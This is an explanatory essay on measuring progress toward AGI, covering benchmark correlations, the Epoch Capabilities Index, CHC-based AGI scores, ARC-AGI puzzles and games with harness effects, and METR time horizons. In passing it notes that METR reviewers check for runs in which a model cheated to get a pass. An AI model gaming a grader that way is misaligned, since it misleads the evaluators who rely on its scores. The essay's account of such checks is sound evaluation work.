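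science score = 46.4 + 0.513 × coding score

For a model that scores 80% on coding, the fitted line predicts 87% on science. But the 95% prediction interval is plus or minus 16 points, which stretches from 71% to above the maximum of 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points below the line, while Claude Opus 4.6, released by the same company in the same month, scored about 3 points above it.

The slope also varied fivefold between companies, from 0.23 extra points on science per extra point on coding for DeepSeek's models to 1.15 for Google's. Amin treats the slope as a measure of how good a company's training recipe is. That seems too strong, because each slope rests on only four to ten releases, and a company's slope will flatten if its science scores are already near the maximum. When Amin left out one company at a time and predicted its science scores from the others, the average error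 ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic.

### From a common factor to general intelligence

Psychologists have argued about the meaning of such correlations since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed them in people's scores on mental tests. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, caused them. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at 0.45 to 0.50, lower than the correlations Epoch AI found between benchmarks.

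*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates two claims that share the name *g*. One is that a single component summarizes the scores, which is a statistical fact about a set of tests. The other is that a single capacity inside the mind causes the correlations between scores. The first can be true without the second, for instance if each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them.

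AI models look more "general" than people if generality is measured by how much of the variation in scores a single component accounts for. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies. In Ilić and Gignac's sample of 591 models, the figure was 66%. But these percentages partly reflect how much the models differ in size and age. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated in a group of children aged 3 to 15, because older children are taller and know more words. Among children of the same age, most of the correlation disappears.

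AI models have improved in a similar way, with more compute and better data each year. Suppose coding and science were separate skills, and developers raised scores on both by 20 points a year. If each score also varied randomly and independently around its trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between the skills would be about 0.92 among models released evenly over three years, but zero among models released on the same day. Epoch AI warns that release dates and training compute strongly affect its own correlations. These factors may also explain why Amin found correlations above 0.87 within individual companies, whose successive releases usually improve on both tests.

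A better test is to compare models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The main component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for models released from September 2024 on, after reasoning models appeared. The average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.43. These declines would be expected if developers had begun to specialize, but the last group contained only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Saturation could also produce the declines, because small random differences matter more when every model scores near the maximum.

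Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

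The difference matters for AGI because no index covers all mental work. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering every economically useful task. A rising ECI would be evidence of progress on the missing tasks too in a deep world, but only on the tasks developers have worked on in a contingent world. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

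Ilić and Gignac suggest calling what the common factor measures "artificial general achievement". According to Krakauer, they found that it resembles crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill) and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems. This is close to Chollet's objection that high scores show skill, not the ability to acquire it.

A forecaster may reply that the cause doesn't matter as long as the index predicts tests that were not used to build it, and there is good evidence that it can. Ho and colleagues related the index to time horizons using about 60% of the models and checked the result on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, while the median single benchmark accounted for 62%. Ruan's predictions of GPT-4's performance as an agent also support this reply. A harder check would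 be whether the index predicts time horizons better than a model's release date alone, since time horizons have risen steadily over time.

The reply justifies using the index to forecast other tests of the same general kind, but only as long as whatever makes the scores correlate persists. If they correlate because developers improve everything at once, the correlation could break down when a developer stops doing so. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. A company that trained a model purely to do AI research could therefore make a major advance toward AGI with little change in the index.

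## Comparing AI with the range of human mental abilities

A capability index combines whatever benchmarks are available, so it can miss abilities that nobody has tested. When psychologists assess people, they start with a list of the abilities that make up human cognition, test each one separately, and look at the profile of scores. Two children with the same total score may need very different help if one reads well but can't hold a phone number in mind and the other has the opposite problem.

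Most major intelligence tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on a century of research into how test scores correlate. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow skills at the bottom.

### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted this theory to AI. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the 2025 framework left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 broad abilities.

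| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of invented words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
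| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, compare or react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's score is capped, so GPT-5 earned no extra points for mathematical ability beyond what is expected of a well-educated adult. Its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from seven domains. Scores in the other three, including both kinds of long-term memory, did not change.

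The models score zero for memory storage because developers freeze them after training, so they start each session without having learned anything from the last one. Developers can work around this by feeding a model a long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a false impression of generality. Processing the record takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect this approach to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

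The framework consists of task descriptions, which evaluators can test with the best datasets available at the time. Because it has no fixed questions, developers can't easily train on the answers, but the score depends on the grader's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that people with no stake in an AI's result set the underlying theory, but evaluators still choose how to adapt the human tests, what memory aids to allow, and how to weight and combine the domains.

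Models newer than GPT-5 seem to have no official score. In August 2026, the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the original scores. The best-known attempt to express the distance to AGI as a percentage therefore covers only two models, both of which OpenAI has since replaced.

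Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom co-authored the score, used it to make a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They considered what it would take to fix each domain where GPT-5 lost points. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models scored barely above chance. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models.

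Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the same essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A model with no memory storage could score at most 90, but a model could reach 95 with half the points for memory storage and full marks everywhere else.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

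A score of 57 does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of people, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their tasks to a sample of adults. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier frameworks for lacking good comparisons with people and for covering too little of human cognition. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
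- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties at once.

For each faculty, an evaluator would test the AI on many secret tasks of varied difficulty and format. The evaluator would then report the AI's percentile, which is the percentage of people it outperforms in a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

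Burnell and colleagues expect an AI above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten to match almost anyone in the sample. If people's scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a 0.5 correlation, which is near the average for human ability tests, only one adult in eleven would meet even the median standard.

Nobody can yet carry out the whole procedure. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many good tests of other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the answers. They also announced a $200,000 contest, which Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle opened in March 2026, for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

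*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a winning entry in the executive functions track. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that it had made a critical mistake by committing to a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and then kept building it. Some frontier models failed at a second set, based on battles between creatures with hidden strengths, although all five human testers found it trivial. This suggests a real weakness, but five testers are far too few to calculate an AI's percentile among humans, which could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100.

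The same designer considered testing metacognition with bets in which a model can answer a question or decline. If a right answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $4, a player who wants the most money on average should answer only when at least 80% sure. Varying the stakes would show the level of confidence implied by the model's choices, which may differ from the confidence it reports.

Burnell and colleagues profiled three hypothetical systems. No one appears to have published a complete profile of a real model since then, so the framework can't yet be used to judge whether AGI is closer than it was in March.

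### How to add up an uneven profile

AI researchers call a system's ability profile *jagged* when it is very strong in some areas and very weak in others compared with people. Any single score hides some of this unevenness, and how much depends on the formula.

Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its ordinary average is 81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. High scores in other domains can therefore make up for a missing ability in the ordinary average but not in the geometric mean.

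Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a compromise based on the generalized mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The examples below are invented.

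| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Nine at 90, one at 30 | 84 | 81 | 80 |
| Nine at 90, one at 1 | 81 | 57 | 51 |
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 | 32 |

On the published domain scores, GPT-4 gets a coherence score of 7 and GPT-5 gets 24. (Fourati used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.) The measure is very sensitive to serious gaps, as intended, but also to small differences near zero. In the table, a single point in the weakest domain raises the coherence score by 19 points, and that point might depend on a grader's lenient reading of one answer.

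Zero scores cause another problem. Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 when the true value is 0. With ten domains, a replacement a hundred times smaller would lower that mean to about 10 without any change in the model.

Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score than to its ordinary average. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are not directly comparable. A stricter alternative would drop the average and use the levels of AI defined by Chojecki (2025) in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, which a system reaches only by passing a threshold in every family of abilities.

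Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this argument. They warn that a model scoring 90 in total with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The dispute is mostly about the headline number, though that is the one most people will see.

### Central abilities and lasting ones

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for a different reason. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience, so the two weaknesses shouldn't lower a system's score equally. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that others depend on, and would estimate the weights partly from how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people.

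His illustrative weights don't achieve this. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, and memory storage gets 7%, less than the 10% it has under equal weighting. The model that scores 90 in nine domains and zero in memory storage would rise from 81 to about 84. GPT-5 would rise from 57 to 64, and GPT-4 from 27 to 30.

The likely reason is that the weights come from comparisons among people, nearly all of whom can form new memories. Such data can show whether people with slightly better memories also reason better, but not what happens to a mind that stores nothing. Reynolds acknowledges that correlations among people are a poor substitute for experiments, and proposes replacing the weights once researchers can impair or strengthen one ability in an AI and measure the effect on the others. That seems the right approach, but for now evaluators have no defensible weights.

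Reynolds also proposes testing more than once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, a single test today would record only the 70%. He suggests measuring whether the profile keeps its shape when conditions change, whether the system retains what someone taught it in an earlier session, and whether it makes fewer errors over repeated attempts. The second measure directly tests for what GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked. The first can miss a uniform decline because it uses the correlation between the old and new profiles. If every score fell by half, it would still show perfect stability.

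### Whether a map of people fits machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and an AI's abilities may not divide along the same lines. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test of reasoning, when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Most people see the shapes easily, so their scores mainly reflect reasoning. The models' image scores also reflected poor vision, which an evaluator could have mistaken for poor reasoning.

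A map of human abilities may also leave out those that people never lack. Designers of tests for adults have little reason to check whether someone who can count five blocks can still do it when the question is reworded. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly (2026) describes in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* as a test of reliability. Its 544 simple prompts, such as counting blocks or reading a sign, come in groups of four, each with one question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

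Some critics doubt that any list would be enough. *a bad definition of agi* compares language models to a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the haircut they asked for and then tells them it looks awful. The essay argues that models lack something most people have, but admits it is hard to say what. This may be true, but an evaluator can't test for a quality nobody has described. The contest winner raises a more practical doubt, which is that decades of research connect people's test results with success at work, while almost nothing comparable exists for AI.

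Burnell and colleagues reply that their list is a starting point. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and that AI will probably develop abilities that aren't on the list. They also accept that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real tasks. This is a reasonable defense of the list, since anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people needs some account of what people can do, but it is less convincing as a defense of borrowed tests. A human baseline shows how hard a task is for people, but evaluators would need separate evidence that the task measures the same faculty in a machine.

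The two frameworks also differ on what counts as having an ability. An AI agent might write notes to a file and consult them a week later. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, so they could credit the agent with memory if it reliably recalled what it needed. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the underlying ability is present, and might call the notes a contortion that makes up for a missing one. The agent could therefore have a severe memory weakness under the Hendrycks framework but no such weakness under the Burnell framework.

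### The weakest ability as a signal

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst parts. The comparison fits jobs done as a chain of steps. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of four steps and 20% on a fifth, and the steps are independent, it completes the job 19% of the time. Perfecting the four strong steps would increase this only to 20%, while raising the weak step to 90% would increase it to 86%.

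The weakest faculty can therefore be more informative than the average for judging how far away AGI is. Khoja and Hiscott also advise looking at where models fall short. A steady rise in the average might come entirely from domains that were already strong. The average could also level off at 90 with memory storage still at zero, and then one new method for memory could supply most of what was missing within a single generation of models. Memory would be the right faculty to watch in that case, but its score might give very little warning.

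AI can affect the economy even while its abilities are uneven. *On Jaggedness* argues that people will rearrange work into sequences of tasks that AI does well. In the five-step job, a person could do the weak step and leave the other four to the model, which would complete all four 96% of the time. Uneven AI could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to design a pandemic pathogen or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI, and such a system might still be unable to remember what its user told it the day before.

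## Tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks

Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten mental faculties, but François Chollet treats it as the core of intelligence. ARC Prize summarizes his definition of intelligence, from the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks".

A high score is weak evidence of intelligence if the developer achieved it through extra practice or data. According to The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to traveling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

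### Puzzles made of colored grids

Chollet released his first test, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only basic ideas about objects and geometry. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every task is unique, so memorizing old ones shouldn't help, and each has too few examples for statistical pattern-matching.

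A made-up task with three example pairs might go like this:

1. The first input grid has four shapes, and the output keeps only one, which is large and red. The rule could be to keep the largest shape or the red one.
2. In the second pair the surviving shape is blue, and again the largest, which rules out color.
3. In the third pair the survivor is small, which rules out size. It has a hole in it, and so did the other two survivors.
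4. The solver finds the shape with a hole in the test grid and draws a new grid containing only that shape.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but requires several steps of reasoning, such as applying one rule after another. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and ARC Prize kept only those that people could solve. People took about five minutes per task on average, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1.

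### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

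One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra approached it in a setup where the model could write and run code:

1. Astra began with movement and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It added the rules for fighting guards in a second program.
3. It wrote a third program to model the moving patrols.
4. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

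An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level it completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. Thinking doesn't count as an action. ARC Prize caps the ratio at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. If a game has five levels, and an AI finishes the first four using twice as many actions as the baseline, each completed level scores 25%. The game score is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or about 17%. At the baseline's efficiency it would be 67%.

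Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline h is the middle result among those who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI can therefore beat a typical person while scoring well below 100%.

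### From near zero to near full marks

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved roughly 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force search over hand-written operations. The best contest result in 2024 was 53.5%, from a system that continued to train during the test. Ordinary language models did badly throughout, regardless of size. Performance improved in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3.

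The table gives later results on the second and third tests. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 keeps only the notes that a model writes for itself between moves, while a provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The o3 score is from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Most of the others are from ARC Prize's *Results* and its announcements, and the standard-harness scores for the last three models are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

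| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 1.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
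| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. It now thinks that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

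The action count measures only one kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed. The count also leaves out what Astra learned before the test. Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account, and a model trained on a large share of the world's text and many simulated tasks has had far more of it than any person. ARC Prize tries to make this irrelevant by inventing unfamiliar games, but it can't see what a company trained its model on.

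Practice probably raised scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct number code for ARC's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. ARC Prize concluded that the training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. It also describes how a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions, so that little in a new test puzzle would be unfamiliar. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones, and harder.

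Results from ARC Prize's annual contest, in which entrants work offline with limited hardware, are another reason for caution. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. One entrant trained a 76-million-parameter model from scratch and got 36% on the public leaderboard, twelve times o3's score in 2025. A model that small can't do most of what o3 could, so a model can get a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 with very little general ability.

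Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a more general system built on an open-source model. It scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and, using a single graphics card for nine hours, 76% on ARC-AGI-3. While playing, it keeps files of rules it has confirmed and guesses it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

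### Whether the ability is in the model

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives one interpretation in its title. There is plenty of evidence that a harness can produce a high score. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such a harness contains its designers' insight into particular games, and that this insight doesn't carry over to others.

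In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and plan with it. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with no changes to the models themselves, reached a combined score of 99% on the public games. The researchers ran one model first, and if it scored below 80 on a game, they ran the other and kept the better result. The public games are easier than the private ones, and anyone can study them. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

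The argument for crediting the model is that OpenAI's adapter contains no advice about games. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results from July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of moves and its own short notes. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also struggle. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, as it does in its products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

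ARC Prize agrees that this is a fair way to test what a product can do, and now publishes both scores. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, by deciding for itself what to write down. That is reasonable, since people write down what they know they will forget.

Most of the progress between July and September must have come from the models rather than the harness, because scores also rose when models were compared under similar conditions. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. With retained reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on harder secret ones. But Astra could use its full ability only when the harness retained its reasoning, so the 99.9% reflects both the model and the harness.

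The choice of harness also affects which company appears to be ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.7% with the adapters, but trails by about 11 points without them.

### What a perfect score leaves open

OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" on the day these results came out, but ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules, a definite way to win, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

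The essay on 虎嗅网 describes another limitation. Astra invented a compact notation to record the positions, rules and plans in each game, and then discarded it. A person who invents a useful notation can improve it over the years and teach it to others. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, so a system can get full marks without retaining anything afterwards. GPT-5 showed the same weakness when it scored zero for memory storage.

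The designers' view of what AI still lacks has changed quickly. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models work well only in fields where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning isn't limited in this way. It also said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still far off. By December, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and ARC Prize acknowledged, according to Faisal, that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalized them.

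ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. This test may be harder to design than the earlier ones because most people rarely produce a new idea on demand. The earlier tests were useful because ordinary people could solve tasks that AI could not. If ordinary testers also fail ARC-AGI-4, a low score will be weak evidence that AI falls short of human-level intelligence.

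### ARC as an early signal

The best evidence for ARC as an early signal comes from its first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2025) argues that this test pinpointed the arrival of reasoning systems in 2024. Scores had barely improved over five years as models grew larger, then rose when a new kind of model appeared. Widely used coding agents followed over the next year. Someone who trusted the test would have had several months' notice of an important change, though the score did not indicate that programming would be affected first.

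Scores have risen faster on later versions of ARC-AGI. The top score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months. On ARC-AGI-3 it went from 0.5% to 99.9% in a little over five months, although the best score on the standard harness was about 81% in December. Three tests of different difficulty aren't enough to establish a trend, and companies may have worked harder on the later ones. Still, the ARC-AGI-3 record tripled between March and June, and a forecaster who expected it to triple again by September would have predicted 4.5%. The actual score on the same harness was 62.7%.

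The scoring rule partly explains the sudden rise. An AI that completes every level scores 11% if it uses three times as many actions as the baseline, 44% if it uses one and a half times as many, and 100% if it matches the baseline. ARC Prize also stops a run when the AI has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a system that would eventually succeed may get no credit. The number of levels completed under a higher action limit would probably have risen earlier.

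Recordings of the games showed some signs of progress before the scores did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% in May. The Decoder describes an attempt in which GPT-5.5 recognized that a game involved mirror images, but kept considering other possibilities, including Tetris and Pong, and never made a plan based on what it had recognized. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it. The near-zero scores made the two models look almost equally incapable, although GPT-5.5 could already do part of what the game required. For ARC-AGI-4, evaluators could record from the start how often a model finds the right idea, even if it can't yet use it.

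## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions that people and AI systems need to finish a game. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's 50% time horizon, is in hours of human work, so it is easier to picture than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rapid growth of time horizons has become one of the most common arguments that AGI is close.

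### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, restate it in statistical terms. It has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer program can mark as passed or failed. The January 2026 version has 228 of them in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
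2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated to get a pass.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, a kind of S-curve, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.

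With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and p is the model's chance of success. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The slope, β, controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. An 8-hour task is one doubling longer, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or 35%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the model's 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. By the same calculation, its 99% horizon is 71 seconds.

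METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar.

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a task would take a person, its success rate has a half-life, meaning it halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. A model with a 4-hour horizon would then succeed at 25% of 8-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 77 minutes instead of 48. The choice of curve therefore matters most to people who need a model to be reliable.

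### What a time horizon does not mean

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR has tried to correct several misreadings.

The hours in a 4-hour horizon describe how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with a 4-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every 4-hour task. METR, which put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

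Repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Most importantly, an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

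### The trend from 2025 to 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. According to a summary on the blog emptysqua.re, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

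METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and found faster growth. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), found a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

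| Result | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
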